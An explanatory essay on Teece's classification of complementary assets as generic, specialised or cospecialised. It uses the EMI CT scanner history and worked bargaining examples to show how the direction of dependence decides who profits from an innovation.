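# Generic, Specialised and Cospecialised Complementary Assets: How Dependence Shapes Who Profits from Innovation

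## Why inventors often lose the profits from their inventions

A complementary asset is anything a firm needs to bring an innovation to market besides the innovation itself, such as factories, distribution, service or data. In his 1986 article "Profiting from Technological Innovation", the economist David Teece argued that the owners of these assets often earn more from a new product than the firm that invented it. He classified the assets as generic, specialised or cospecialised, according to how the asset and the innovation depend on each other.

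*Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, Teece's revision of that article, begins with the CT scanner. A CT (computed tomography) scanner takes X-ray readings through the body from many angles, and a computer uses them to produce a picture of a single slice. The British company EMI invented the machine and was the first to sell it, but was out of the business eight years after entering the American market.

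### The EMI scanner

Around 1970, EMI was mainly a music company, with the Beatles under contract, but it also had a smaller electronics division. One of its research engineers, Godfrey Hounsfield, began working on the CT scanner in 1967. According to *How CT happened* (Schulz, Stein and Pelc, 2021), the project needed only £69,000 in total funding to reach its first scan of a live patient, on 1 October 1971.

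EMI's managers disagreed about whether to try selling the CT scanner. *EMI and the CT Scanner (A)* (Bartlett, 1983) describes a March 1972 proposal to the board to spend £6 million on a British factory, about half of what the company could invest that year. The opponents pointed out that medical products made up less than 0.5% of EMI's sales and that the company had no working knowledge of the North American hospital market, where most of the demand would be. Five firms held roughly 80% of the world market for X-ray equipment, and General Electric (GE) had an estimated 30% of the American market.

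John Powell, EMI's technical director, championed the plan. He thought Hounsfield's expertise and the patents would give the company three or four years, perhaps more, to build a solid position. He rejected licensing, and EMI went ahead alone. He argued that the big X-ray firms might hold back the scanner to protect their existing sales, and that a licence would in any case mean "selling our birthright".

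At first this looked like an excellent decision. At a radiologists' meeting in Chicago in December 1972, hospitals placed orders with non-refundable deposits of $100,000. The Mayo Clinic scanned its first patient in June 1973, and Massachusetts General Hospital had its machine running about a month later. *Playing leap-frog with Elephants* (Mitchell, 1991), a detailed business-school case on the industry, reports that American sales of CT scanners grew from $7 million in 1973 to $360 million in 1977.

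Hospitals buying a scanner also needed training and fast repairs, because the machine was far more sophisticated than the equipment their staff were used to. *Computed Tomography Scanners* (1978), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, gave a price of $300,000 to $700,000 per scanner and running and maintenance costs of several hundred thousand dollars a year. With that much money tied up, a hospital needed to avoid long stoppages. Independent repair firms existed, but as Mitchell explains, they rarely knew enough about a new technology to service it properly in its early years, so the maker had to do it. The maker's sales and service staff also passed complaints and suggestions back to the designers, which mattered a great deal because the product was still changing every year.

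At the end of 1974, EMI had only five people in direct sales and service for the whole United States. Its manufacturing backlog soon passed a year, and its Chicago assembly plant did not start work until late 1976.

GE had the largest direct distribution system in American radiology. Radiologists had dealt with the X-ray companies for decades, to the point where a hospital might buy nearly everything from GE, or a whole region might favour Picker, another old X-ray firm. Technicare, the other rival that Teece singles out, had a narrower base. It made nuclear imaging equipment, so it already sold to hospitals, but it had some trouble winning over the X-ray departments that were now buying most of the scanners. Mitchell's figures for the American market run as follows:

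| Year | US CT sales ($ million) | EMI share | Technicare share | GE share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 7 | 100% | – | – |
| 1974 | 20 | 98% | – | – |
| 1975 | 80 | 71% | 11% | 1% |
| 1976 | 160 | 37% | 46% | 3% |
| 1977 | 360 | 41% | 20% | 17% |

Teece dates EMI's loss of the lead to 1978. According to Mitchell, EMI first lost it in 1976, when Technicare's faster whole-body scanner sold well, regained it in 1977 with an improved model and a larger American sales force, and lost it again in 1978. On either account, EMI led for about three years, close to Powell's forecast of three or four, but in that time it did not build a sales and service organisation that could compete with GE's.

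EMI's patents did not give it more time. Most competitors ignored them, expecting to settle or to have them struck down in court. EMI had itself settled with an American researcher who had filed for a CT patent in the early 1960s, which probably did not make its own claims look stronger. It began suing rivals only in the late 1970s.

GE's new scanner was also faster, sweeping a fan-shaped beam around the patient in about five seconds, against 18 or 20 for EMI's body scanner. EMI's British managers believed that their machine's better pictures would matter more than speed, but the company's American engineers disagreed. According to JIRA's *Development of the EMI 7070 and Beyond*, headquarters would not give the engineers the mathematics for reconstructing an image, and one of them had to reverse-engineer the company's own software. That account comes from a firm some of the engineers later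 founded, so it gives their side of the dispute. Their fast scanner, the 7070, reached its first hospital in March 1979 after a nine-month delay and drew more than 80 orders within a year. By then GE had an improved model and was discounting heavily to hospitals that already used its X-ray equipment.

The market had also shrunk. Under the Federal Register's *National Guidelines for Health Planning* (1978), health planners were to approve an additional scanner only if every existing one in the area was handling more than 2,500 patient procedures a year. The United States accounted for two-thirds of world sales, so this hurt all manufacturers, especially those with small market shares.

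EMI, short of cash, merged with Thorn Electrical Industries in 1979. Hounsfield shared the Nobel Prize that October. On 30 April 1980 Thorn EMI sold the scanner business, and GE took over the American parts and service operation. Thorn EMI kept the main CT patents and eventually licensed them to every manufacturer, for what Schulz and colleagues describe as many tens of millions of pounds, but other firms made the larger profits.

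Teece says that his concepts explain the outcome "in large measure", but the EMI story alone can't settle how much was due to missing complementary assets, because feuding laboratories and a collapse in demand could have ruined even a company with a fine service network. The other entrants provide better evidence. About twenty companies entered the business in its first ten years, and Schulz and colleagues list what became of each. Eight of them, including EMI, had come from outside medicine, and seven of those were gone by 1984. The drug companies and nuclear imaging firms, including Technicare, had all left by 1986. Of the eight that already sold medical imaging equipment, seven were still selling CT scanners in 1996. Teece would expect this pattern, but it is not a clean test, because the established imaging firms also had more money and long experience with X-rays, and GE solved a technical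 problem (false rings in the images) that had troubled every scanner of its type.

Teece thinks that EMI could probably have found a partner, such as Siemens, to supply what it lacked. This is plausible, since Siemens distributed Technicare's scanners in Europe. Ceccagnoli and Rothaermel (2008), in *Appropriating the Returns from Innovation*, go further and suggest that EMI would have done best to license the scanner to GE itself. But partnership also carried risks. EMI licensed the scanner to Toshiba, its Japanese distributor, which by early 1978 was developing its own scanner from the licensed design.

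### Creating value and capturing it

The CT scanner spared patients some painful and dangerous procedures and became one of the most important tools in medicine, but EMI, which invented it, received too little of the gains.

Economists distinguish between creating value and capturing it. An innovation creates value to the extent that it makes society as a whole, including customers and rival firms, better off. Value capture is the share of that total gain that a given party keeps as profit. *The Logic of Appropriability* (Winter, 2006) defines V as the total benefit, S as the inventor's share and C as the cost of making the invention. The inventor receives S × V, the rest of society receives (1 − S) × V, and an inventor who can foresee these amounts will go ahead only if S × V is greater than C.

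Suppose an invention costs 10 to make and creates a benefit of 100. An inventor who captures 15% of the benefit receives 15 and gains 5. One who captures 5% receives 5 and loses 5, although the world is better off by 90. A small share therefore does no harm to progress as long as it covers the cost, though it does reduce the inventor's profit. If the benefit is large enough, even a tiny share will cover the cost.

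Economists had worked on what determines S long before 1986, but Winter argues that they had left a central part of the question unanswered. Joseph Schumpeter had pointed out that if rivals could copy an innovation instantly, competition would wipe out the innovator's profit, so some departure from perfect competition was necessary. In a 1962 paper, Kenneth Arrow compared the rewards for inventing in competitive and monopolised industries. He assumed that the inventor held a perfect patent and that, in a monopolised industry, the monopolist was the inventor. The second assumption meant that he never had to ask how an outside inventor would split the proceeds with a powerful incumbent, which was the situation EMI faced.

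### Teece's question and his three-part answer

Teece set out to explain why highly creative pioneers often fail to capture much of the return on their innovations. EMI was one of many such pioneers. Royal Crown was first with a diet cola but lost the advantage to Coca-Cola and Pepsi almost at once, and Bowmar introduced the pocket calculator but went out of business. By contrast, IBM's 1981 personal computer was an enormous success although it contained no particularly advanced technology. Some pioneers do keep their lead. Intel invented the microprocessor and still had a leading position more than thirty years later.

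Teece defines an innovation as technical knowledge about how to do something better than the current state of the art. For EMI, this was the knowledge of how to turn X-ray readings into a picture. *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy* (Teece, 2018) later spelled out how the 1986 article had narrowed the problem to keep it manageable. The article dealt with a single, autonomous product innovation, meaning roughly one that could reach the market without a redesign of everything around it. It also assumed that the product was commercially viable, which most inventions are not, and asked only how the profits from such a product are divided.

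Teece's explanation has three parts. The first is the appropriability regime, which is how well the law and the nature of the technology protect an innovation from imitation. He calls a regime "tight" if the protection is good and "loose" if it is bad. Coca-Cola's regime is tight because it can sell its drink everywhere while keeping the syrup formula secret. EMI's regime for the CT scanner was loose because the machine combined X-ray, computing and display technologies that other firms already understood, and a competitor such as GE, one of the first customers, could buy one and take it apart.

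The second part is the dominant design, the product form on which an industry settles, after which competition shifts towards price and scale. The Model T Ford played this role for cars. Before a dominant design emerges, firms make small numbers of very different products on general-purpose equipment. Afterwards they invest in specialised machinery to cut costs. A pioneer in a loose regime is at risk because a follower can copy the basic idea, change the details and end up with the dominant design. CT scanners went through four designs in five years. The design that prevailed had a fan beam that rotated together with its detectors, while EMI's best-selling machines used an older design.

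Complementary assets are the third part. Almost any innovation needs manufacturing, marketing and after-sales support, and some need other products too, as a computer needs software. In Teece's example of the cardiac pacemaker, the technology was easy to imitate, so success soon depended on who had the easiest access to specialised marketing.

In Teece's account, the three factors operate roughly in sequence. Complementary assets "do not loom large" while designs are still changing, but become critical once volumes rise and price begins to matter. The scanner fits this only loosely. In 1977 nobody knew which type of machine would win, and many hospitals were delaying purchases for that reason. But sales and service networks already determined which firms won orders, because a hospital needed training and repairs from the day its first scanner arrived.

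A harder problem is that the third part, as it stands, does not explain which complementary assets let their owners take the profit, or why. EMI lacked much more than a service network. Outside suppliers accounted for 75% to 80% of the scanner's manufacturing cost, and the machine was useless without its minicomputer, which EMI bought from Data General. The scanner also needed electricity and someone to deliver it. All of these were necessary to bring the scanner to market, so all of them count as complementary assets, yet GE ended up with the scanner business rather than Data General or the delivery company.

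## The three categories and the two directions of dependence

Teece classifies complementary assets by how far the innovation and the asset depend on each other. A generic asset is a general-purpose one that doesn't need to be tailored to the innovation. With a specialised asset, the dependence runs only one way, which he calls "unilateral", and with a cospecialised asset it runs both ways.

Here, one thing depends on another if it loses value without it. A new type of engine depends on repair shops if drivers will not buy a car that nobody can repair. A repair shop depends on the engine if its tools are useless for any other job. Either kind of dependence can exist without the other, so Teece drew a diagram with two axes, one for how much the innovation depends on the asset and one for how much the asset depends on the innovation.

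An asset is generic when both kinds of dependence are low and cospecialised when both are high. Teece calls it specialised when only one is high. With innovation-side dependence, the innovation would lose much of its value without this particular asset, but the asset would do nearly as well without the innovation. With asset-side dependence, the asset would lose much of its value without the innovation, but the innovation would hardly suffer without the asset. Teece has no separate names for these two cases, although the inventor should worry about the first and the asset's owner about the second.

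### Working through the four corners

Teece's example of a generic asset is a factory that makes running shoes. Nearly all its equipment can be general-purpose, so a firm with a new shoe can take the design to another factory, and a factory that loses the order can make another firm's shoes. Electronic calculators could also reach customers through generic assets. Rothaermel and Hill (2005), in *Technological Discontinuities and Complementary Assets*, note that they were reliable enough to need no servicing and that general office-equipment shops could sell them. The older electromechanical calculators had needed more support, and their makers' sales and service skills lost much of their value.

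The moulds for the soles are the one kind of equipment in a shoe factory that is not general-purpose. A mould cut for one sole can't make a different one, so it is nearly worthless if the shoe fails. But the shoe's designer can have another mould cut for a modest sum and with a short delay. By Teece's definitions, the mould is therefore a specialised asset with asset-side dependence, while the rest of the factory is generic. The categories apply to individual assets, so one factory can contain assets from more than one category.

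Teece's discussion of petrochemicals includes a much more expensive case of asset-side dependence. A licensee builds a plant around a chemical process, and the plant then needs the licensor's catalyst, the material that makes the reaction run at a useful speed. The licensee can't easily make its own, because a catalyst's most important properties come from its physical structure, and analysing a sample does not reveal how to produce that structure. If the licensee breaks the contract, the licensor can stop supplying the catalyst, and the plant may have to close. The licensor would lose only one customer, and it can license the process to others.

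Teece's example of a cospecialised asset is the repair shops that Mazda needed when it introduced the rotary engine, which has a spinning rotor in place of pistons. Mazda depended on these shops because ordinary garages could not service the engine, and the car would have been very hard to sell without servicing. Teece says that the dependence was mutual but doesn't explain how the shops depended on Mazda. Their dependence looks weaker, because the building and the lifts would serve any car, and a mechanic who can mend a rotary engine can presumably mend an ordinary one. Only the special tools, spare parts and training for the rotary engine have no other use.

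Container shipping is a better example. It needed ships built to carry stacks of identical boxes and terminals with cranes to lift them. Those ships and terminals are worth little unless shippers use containers, and containers are of little use without them.

His last example is trucks. Container shipping needs trucks to carry the boxes inland, but a truck can switch from carrying containers to working as a flatbed at low cost. Container shipping therefore depends on trucking more than trucking depends on container shipping, which looks like a clear case of innovation-side dependence.

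Whether trucking is a specialised asset for container shipping depends on whether one means the whole industry or a single firm. Container shipping could not do without the trucking industry, but it could easily replace any one trucking firm. Teece compares shipping with trucking as a whole, but it makes more sense to measure dependence on a particular asset and its owner. If dependence on a whole class of assets were enough, electricity would count as a specialised asset for almost every modern innovation, and the category would be useless. By the narrower measure, a single trucking firm is a generic asset. Trucking becomes specialised only if the truckers act together, as in a strike or a cartel, or if one firm owns most of the trucks.

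### What other writers mean by "specialised"

Teece gave one name to two opposite cases, so later writers have interpreted the term in different ways.

Rothaermel and Hill studied how established firms fared after a new technology made their technical know-how obsolete. They describe generic assets as "commodity-type" assets that a firm can obtain in the open market, and specialised assets as unique assets that are critical to commercialising the innovation. They count cospecialised assets as specialised because they consider the difference between one-way and two-way dependence "not critical" to their analysis.

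This is mostly reasonable for their question, which is whether a newcomer with a better technology needs something that the established firms already have. The answer depends only on whether the innovation depends on the asset, and it does so both when the two are cospecialised and when the dependence is only on the innovation's side. Their main example of a specialised asset also fits. GE's reputation for quality and service in hospital equipment would help to sell a CT scanner but was just as useful for selling X-ray machines. Taken literally, however, their label also covers the sole mould and the petrochemical plant, which give their owners no power over a newcomer. Ceccagnoli and Rothaermel merge the two categories in the same way and for the same reason.

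*Going Headless?* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) is about companies that sell AI products to particular professions, such as accountants and lawyers. It defines a specialised asset as one that depends on the innovation, while the innovation "could in principle work with substitute assets". An asset in that position ought to give its owner little leverage. Yet the paper's example is a company's proprietary data about its field, and it says that such data shift the advantage towards their owner.

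This doesn't follow from their definition. If the AI product can run on other data, but the data have no use without the AI product, the owner of the data is the weaker party. Proprietary data may still be valuable to own, but that would have to be because the product works noticeably worse without them or because hardly anyone else has comparable data. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026), a companion paper by the same two writers, defines only the cospecialised case by the direction of dependence and leaves the direction of "specialised" open.

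*Teece (1986)* (2016), a set of online reading notes, offers perhaps the clearest reading. Either the innovation has to be adapted to the asset or the asset to the innovation, though the notes confusingly call both cases cospecialised. They also bring out a rule of thumb that the side that adapts usually becomes the dependent one. A petrochemical company that designs its plant around somebody else's process, for example, depends on that process. The rule fails when the adaptation is cheap to undo, as it is for a truck.

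So the phrase "specialised complementary asset" doesn't by itself show who is in the stronger position, and two papers can use it with opposite meanings.

### A practical test

The quickest way to classify an asset is to ask what the innovator and the asset's owner would each lose by switching to their next best partner, and how long the switch would take.

Jacobides, Cennamo and Gawer (2018), in *Towards a theory of ecosystems*, support this approach, though they write about groups of firms rather than pairs. They argue that how strongly a firm is attached to a group depends on how far it can redeploy its investment elsewhere, and on how much it would have to spend on new tools and customisation to do so. The time this takes also matters, because the firm's losses grow each month while competitors keep advancing.

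As an example of innovation-side dependence, suppose a small firm has invented a surgical instrument that a distributor sells to hospitals. The instrument earns the inventor 10 a month and the distributor 5 a month. If they part, the inventor needs a year to train another distributor's sales staff. It earns only 2 a month during that year and 9 a month afterwards. Over two years it therefore earns 132 instead of 240, a loss of 45%. The old distributor needs one month to replace the instrument with another product that earns just as much, so it loses 5 of the 120 it would have earned, or about 4%.

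Suppose instead that the distributor has spent heavily on a training centre with equipment that fits only this instrument, and would need ten months to find a replacement product. It would then lose 50 out of 120, or about 42%, and the two sides would be cospecialised. If the inventor could also replace the distributor within a month, only the distributor would depend on the other side, which is asset-side dependence. The product, the hospitals and the distributor's job are the same in all three versions.

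The test also helps with the assets that EMI lacked. EMI could have replaced a delivery company within days. Replacing Data General would have taken longer because EMI would have had to adapt its software to another maker's minicomputer, but other firms made minicomputers, and Data General had plenty of other customers. EMI could not build a sales and service network to match GE's, even after several years of hiring. GE could use its network to sell and maintain X-ray equipment whether or not EMI's scanner existed. Of the three assets, EMI depended heavily only on the sales and service network, which did not depend on EMI's scanner.

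One weakness of the test is that it measures dependence at a single point in time. The distributor can leave the inventor at no cost before it builds its training centre, but not afterwards. The test also doesn't distinguish between two reasons why switching can be expensive. There may be no suitable alternative, or there may be many that other firms have already taken.

### Scarcity and importance

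The second of those reasons is scarcity, which is easy to confuse with dependence. Winter separates the two in describing the simplest situation an innovator can face. Everything the innovation needs already exists "in precisely the required form", which is a matter of fit, and the innovator can buy it in competitive markets at established prices, which is a matter of availability. Winter adds the condition that these prices would hardly move even if the innovation spread as far as it could. A general-purpose asset can fit the innovation and still fail this last condition if the innovation is big enough to use up the supply.

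Teece is less worried about shortages of generic assets, because he thinks that general-purpose equipment and skills are "almost by definition" always available in an industry. Even when they run short, firms can add more without much risk, since they can use the equipment for something else if the product fails. They can't reuse specialised capital this way, so they are slow to commit to it. Teece is probably right over several years, but a two-year shortage of generic capacity can still ruin an innovator with a three-year lead.

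Some writers use "specialised" to mean scarce. *Old Moats for New Models*, by Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, deals with assets to which established firms "can ration access". Its list of such assets for the makers of foundation models (large AI models trained on broad data, on which many products can be built) starts with the computing environment. Hydari and Muzaffar, by contrast, class computing power as generic, because "anyone can rent compute".

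Both can be right, because the innovations are different. A company that sells software to lawyers can rent the modest computing power it needs, while a company training a foundation model needs so much that it may struggle to get it. But the chips are general-purpose in either case and can run other people's software, so for the model developer they are closer to a generic asset in short supply than to a specialised one.

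An asset can also be specialised without being scarce. The sole mould fits only one shoe, but any competent toolmaker can cut another.

Specialised assets are often scarce in practice, and Ceccagnoli and Rothaermel give two reasons. Firms build up many of these assets over long periods, which makes them hard to copy. Firms that fear depending on others also tend to take control of such assets, which leaves fewer on the market. The second reason implies that scarcity is partly a result of dependence. Even so, an innovator can deal with the two in different ways. Redesigning a product to fit another asset can reduce dependence, but it doesn't help if that asset is unavailable too.

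Importance is different from dependence. An asset is important if a great deal of value would be lost were nobody able to use that kind of asset. Teece cites an econometric estimate that the adoption of containers by 22 OECD countries between 1967 and 1982 raised the value of trade by 1,240%. Trucks were indispensable to that increase, but a shipping line that fell out with one trucking firm could hire another. Similarly, the large share of the scanner's manufacturing cost that went to EMI's suppliers shows that their parts mattered to the product, but not that the product depended on any one supplier.

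### Other senses of "complement"

Economists had been using the word "complement" for about a century before Teece wrote, mostly for something else. In his 2018 article Teece conceded that his original treatment had been "broad brush", and listed six senses of the word:

- Production (John Hicks): when one input becomes cheaper, firms use more of the other.
- Consumption (Francis Edgeworth and Vilfredo Pareto): people get more out of two goods together than apart, so a rise in demand for one raises demand for the other.
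- Asset prices (Jack Hirshleifer): an innovation moves the prices of related assets, and an inventor who sees this coming can bet on it. Eli Whitney, who patented the cotton gin in 1794 and died poor, might have done better by buying cotton land.
- Input oligopoly (Antoine Cournot): two monopolists sell inputs that customers use together, and because each ignores the other when setting its price, the total is too high even for their own good.
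- Technological (Teece himself): an innovation pays off fully only once somebody creates or redesigns another technology, as electricity needed electric motors.
- Innovational (Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg): improvements in a widely used technology raise productivity in the industries that apply it.

Several of these can be true of the same pair of goods, and none of them determines which firm would lose more if the two stopped dealing with each other. Cars and petrol are textbook complements, since cheaper cars increase petrol sales, but no car maker depends on any particular oil company.

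Jacobides and colleagues offer a shorter and more useful list of three kinds of complementarity: generic, unique and supermodular. A cup, boiling water and a tea bag are generic complements. Tea requires all three, but the drinker can buy them from anyone, and their makers don't need to coordinate. Coffee and coffee machines were also generic complements until Nestlé's Nespresso put the coffee into capsules and encouraged manufacturers to build machines for them.

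A complementarity is unique, in the strict version, if "A doesn't 'function' without B", like the two ends of a pipeline. In the looser version, A works with a substitute for B but is worth most with B itself. The dependence can run in one direction or both, and Jacobides and colleagues equate the two-way kind with Teece's cospecialisation. One-way unique complementarity covers both of his specialised cases. Their scheme improves on Teece's wording because its users have to say whether A needs B or B needs A.

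Supermodular complementarity has no place in Teece's diagram. It means that more of A makes B more valuable. Suppose a phone without apps is worth 300 to a customer, apps without a phone are worth nothing, and the two together are worth 400. Adding the apps creates 100 if the customer has a phone and nothing otherwise, a difference of 100. Adding the phone creates 400 if the customer has the apps and 300 otherwise, which is again a difference of 100. The two differences must always be equal, because they are the same sum done in a different order:

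(value of both − value of A alone) − (value of B alone − value of neither)

This number therefore describes the pair and can't show a direction. Jacobides and colleagues do allow for one-way supermodularity, but only by counting the benefit to each party separately. The dependence in the same example is very lopsided, because the phone keeps three-quarters of its value without the apps, while the apps are worthless without the phone.

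Jacobides and colleagues discuss a nearly identical case and conclude that an app and an operating system are complements in both senses. The app doesn't function without the operating system, while the operating system runs without most apps but becomes more valuable as their number grows. As in the trucking problem, the owner of the operating system needs apps in general but can do without nearly any one of them, whereas each developer needs that particular operating system, or at least has to rewrite the app to leave it.

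The table lists Teece's categories, with the direction of dependence added. "Parting" means that each side must settle for its next best partner.

| Case | Effect of parting on the innovation | Effect of parting on the asset | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | Small loss, quickly made good | Small loss, quickly made good | Running-shoe factory; electricity; any one trucking firm |
| Specialised, with innovation-side dependence | Loses much of its value | Keeps most of its value | GE's sales and service network, for a CT scanner; the whole trucking industry, for container shipping |
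| Specialised, with asset-side dependence | Keeps most of its value | Loses much of its value | Mould for one shoe's sole; petrochemical plant built around a licensed process |
| Cospecialised | Loses much of its value | Loses much of its value | Container ships and terminals; tools and training for Mazda's rotary engine |

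## How dependence, scarcity and imitation divide the profit

An innovator and the owner of an asset it needs have to agree on a price, which depends partly on what each would lose if they failed to agree. *Power-Dependence Relations*, by the sociologist Richard Emerson (1962), equates A's power over B with B's dependence on A. B's dependence grows with how much B wants what A controls, and shrinks as B finds it easier to get the same thing elsewhere. Emerson gave the equation no units because he meant it to cover children and their playmates as well as house-builders and their lenders. For firms bargaining over money, economists have a simple rule that converts each side's alternatives into an amount of money.

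### The equal-split rule

A party's outside option is what it would earn if it did not deal with this partner. Suppose two firms can earn 100 by working together and their outside options are 20 and 10. Apart they would earn 30 in total, so working together is worth an extra 70. Under the equal-split rule, each firm receives its outside option plus half of the extra 70, so the first earns 55 and the second earns 45.

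The rule goes back to the mathematician John Nash, who asked in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) which agreement would satisfy four conditions. The two sides must waste none of the gain, and they must receive equal amounts if their positions are identical. The agreement must also stay the same if either side measures its benefit in different units, or if an option they would have rejected anyway is removed.

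The only agreement that meets all these conditions is the one that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. If an extra pound is worth the same to each firm however much it already has, the product is largest when the gains are equal. In the example, a split of 55 and 45 gives each firm 35 more than its outside option, for a product of 1,225. A split of 60 and 40 gives gains of 40 and 30, for a product of 1,200.

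### The four kinds of dependence in numbers

Suppose an innovator earns 100 from using an innovation with a particular asset, before paying for the asset. General-purpose assets of that type rent for a normal rental of 10, which just covers the cost of providing one.

If the asset is generic, like the running-shoe factory, the innovator can hire another for 10 and keep 90, and the owner can rent its factory to someone else for 10. These outside options add up to 100, so the two firms gain nothing by working with each other rather than with someone else. The innovator gets 90 and the owner gets 10.

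With innovation-side dependence, the innovation needs a particular asset, and no other will do nearly as well. Suppose the asset is the only sales network that hospitals trust. Without a deal, the innovator could earn only 20 by selling through the post, and the owner could earn 10 from other customers. If they can earn 100 together, the deal adds 70. Splitting that gain equally leaves the innovator with 55 and the owner with 45.

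The mould for a shoe's sole is an example of asset-side dependence. The innovator could have another mould made for 10, so its outside option is 90. The owner's outside option is zero because the mould has no other use. Dealing with the owner saves the innovator the 10 that a replacement would cost. The two sides split this gain equally, so the innovator gets 95 and the owner gets 5.

If the innovation and the asset are cospecialised, the innovator could earn only 20 elsewhere and the asset's owner nothing. They gain 80 by dealing with each other and split it equally, so the innovator gets 60 and the owner 40.

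| Case | Outside options (innovator, owner) | Gain from dealing | Innovator gets | Owner gets | Owner's quasi-rent | Owner's profit after the asset's cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 90, 10 | 0 | 90 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Specialised, innovation-side dependence | 20, 10 | 70 | 55 | 45 | 35 | 35 |
| Specialised, asset-side dependence | 90, 0 | 10 | 95 | 5 | 5 | −5 |
| Cospecialised | 20, 0 | 80 | 60 | 40 | 40 | 30 |

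A quasi-rent is the amount by which an asset's earnings in its present use exceed what it could earn in its next best use. It differs from profit because it does not subtract the cost of providing the asset. The mould's owner has a quasi-rent of 5, because the mould would earn nothing elsewhere, but loses money because the mould cost 10 to provide. The owner of the cospecialised asset has the largest quasi-rent in the table, but a quarter of it goes to pay for the asset. An owner would lose the quasi-rent if the deal ended, so an owner with a large one is open to hold-up, in which a partner demands better terms after the owner has invested.

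The owner of a specialised asset can get either the best result or the worst, depending on whether the innovator depends on the asset or the asset depends on the innovator. The owner of a cospecialised asset, where the dependence runs both ways, gets a result between these, only 5 less than an owner whose asset the innovator needs but who also has other customers.

The reason is easier to see if one starts from the normal rental and asks what each side would lose by parting at that price. This is the same test as in the example of the surgical instrument. In the cospecialised case, the innovator would fall from 90 to 20, a loss of 70, and the owner from 10 to nothing, a loss of 10. Half the difference is 30, and the owner's payment is 30 above the normal rental. The calculation works for every row:

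payment = normal rental + ½ × (innovator's loss from parting − owner's loss from parting)

With innovation-side dependence, the innovator would lose 70 and the asset owner 0, so the payment is 10 + 35 = 45. With asset-side dependence, the innovator would lose 0 and the asset owner 10, so the payment is 10 − 5 = 5. Emerson called the difference between the two sides' power the "power advantage", and the price in this formula depends only on that difference. If an asset is cospecialised, both sides would lose much of their value, but either could lose more money.

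In the table, the owner has little to lose because the asset costs little compared with the innovation. Suppose instead that the asset is a chemical plant that costs 60 to build, and the outside options are still 20 and 0. The innovator still gets 60 and the owner 40, but the owner is now 20 short of its costs. Both assets are cospecialised, yet the owner in the table makes a good profit, while the plant's owner would have done better not to build.

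If the two losses are large and equal, the owner receives the normal rental, as it would for a generic asset. Emerson warned that this does not mean power is absent. Either side could still seriously harm the other, whereas the shoe designer and the factory could part without much harm.

The equal-split rule can also show whether existing terms match the two sides' bargaining positions. In the surgical-instrument example, the inventor earned 240 over two years and the distributor 120, and their outside options were 132 and 115. They earn 113 more together than apart, so under the rule the inventor would get 188.5 and the distributor 171.5. The distributor could therefore press for about 50 more than it receives. Once it has built the training centre, its outside option drops to 70 and its share under the rule drops to 149.

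### Does the gain have to be split equally?

Two firms need not split a gain equally. In *Back to Bargaining Basics*, Rasmusen (2020) gives two separate justifications for an equal split, Nash's conditions and a 1982 model by Ariel Rubinstein in which the two sides take turns making offers. Rasmusen adds a simpler model in which each side chooses how tough to be, and being tougher makes the talks more likely to collapse. Similar bargainers again split the gain equally, but if one is more risk-averse, that one gets less. An inventor with a single product has more to fear from a collapse than a distributor with hundreds, so an equal split probably overstates what such an inventor would get.

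The limits on each side's share can be set more firmly than the exact split. *The Added-Value Theory of Business* (Adam Brandenburger and Barry Nalebuff, strategy+business) defines a party's added value as the total value created with that party minus the total created without it. With only two parties, this is the total minus the other side's outside option, so under innovation-side dependence the owner's added value is 100 − 20, or 80. *Value-Based Business Strategy* (Brandenburger and Stuart) shows that under certain conditions a firm cannot capture more than its added value. If the owner demanded 85, for example, the innovator would keep only 15, less than the 20 it could get by selling through the post.

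The owner's payment must therefore lie between its own outside option and its added value:

- Generic: exactly 10.
- Innovation-side dependence: between 10 and 80.
- Asset-side dependence: between 0 and 10.
- Cospecialised: between 0 and 80.

The equal split is the midpoint of each range. For a generic asset, the choice of splitting rule makes no difference. When only the asset depends on the innovation, the owner never gets more than the normal rental, however well it bargains. Bargaining skill matters much only when the innovation depends on the asset.

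The ranking of the last two cases in the table also holds when the gain is split unequally. If the owner receives a fraction *s* of the gain, it gets 10 + 70*s* with innovation-side dependence and 80*s* if the asset is cospecialised, and the first is larger whenever *s* is below 1. With a quarter of the gain, the owner would get 27.5 and 20 respectively. Chatain and Zemsky (2012) identify a class of games between buyers and suppliers in which each supplier's share is its added value multiplied by its relative bargaining power. The cospecialised owner's share under an equal split fits this formula, since it is half of an added value of 80, or 40.

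Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, make a more damaging objection. They think economists have often been naive to treat a party's outside option as what it gets during a disagreement. In their analysis, an outside option affects the deal only if the party would actually leave to take it. In their bargaining experiment, this prediction did well against the conventional one.

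Suppose neither firm earns anything while the talks last, so they start from 50 each. With innovation-side dependence, the innovator won't give up 50 to earn 20, and the owner won't give up 50 to earn 10. Neither can credibly threaten to leave, so the split stays at 50–50. The cospecialised case also gives 50–50, which removes the difference between 45 and 40. In the other two cases, the innovator would leave for 90 rather than accept 50, so it gets 90 and the owner gets 10. Owners whom the innovator needs still earn much more than owners it can replace.

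The right calculation depends on whether a firm can use its alternative while it is still negotiating. A truck can carry other loads during a dispute, and a sales force can go on selling X-ray machines. If the owner earns 10 in this way during the talks and the innovator earns nothing, the split becomes 45 for the innovator and 55 for the owner, so the owner with other customers again does better than the cospecialised one. But an owner whose only alternative is to sell a plant for scrap can do so just once, so the scrap value should affect the deal only if it is worth more than the deal.

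### When several firms hold the technology or the asset

A third firm can change the result far more than any adjustment to the split. Suppose two firms hold the same technology, each could earn 20 without the asset, and the owner will deal with only one of them. If the first offers the owner 45 of their joint profit of 100, the second will offer 50, because keeping 50 is better than earning 20. They outbid each other until the owner gets 80 and the winner keeps 20, the same as the loser earns.

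The bidding may go higher, because the 20 came from selling through the post, and two firms selling the same product that way would undercut each other until neither made a profit. The technology would then be worthless without the asset, so each firm would bid up to 100 for the asset and its owner would get the whole 100.

In this situation the owner gets 80 whether its asset could earn 10 elsewhere or nothing, because its alternative to one innovator is now the other. Outside options are therefore a poor guide to how profit is divided among three or more parties. As the strategy+business article explains, when one party walks away, the others may still be able to create much more together than each could alone. Added value takes account of this. The three firms can create 120 in total, including the 20 that the losing innovator earns, and the owner and either innovator could create 100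 without the other, so each innovator's added value is only 20.

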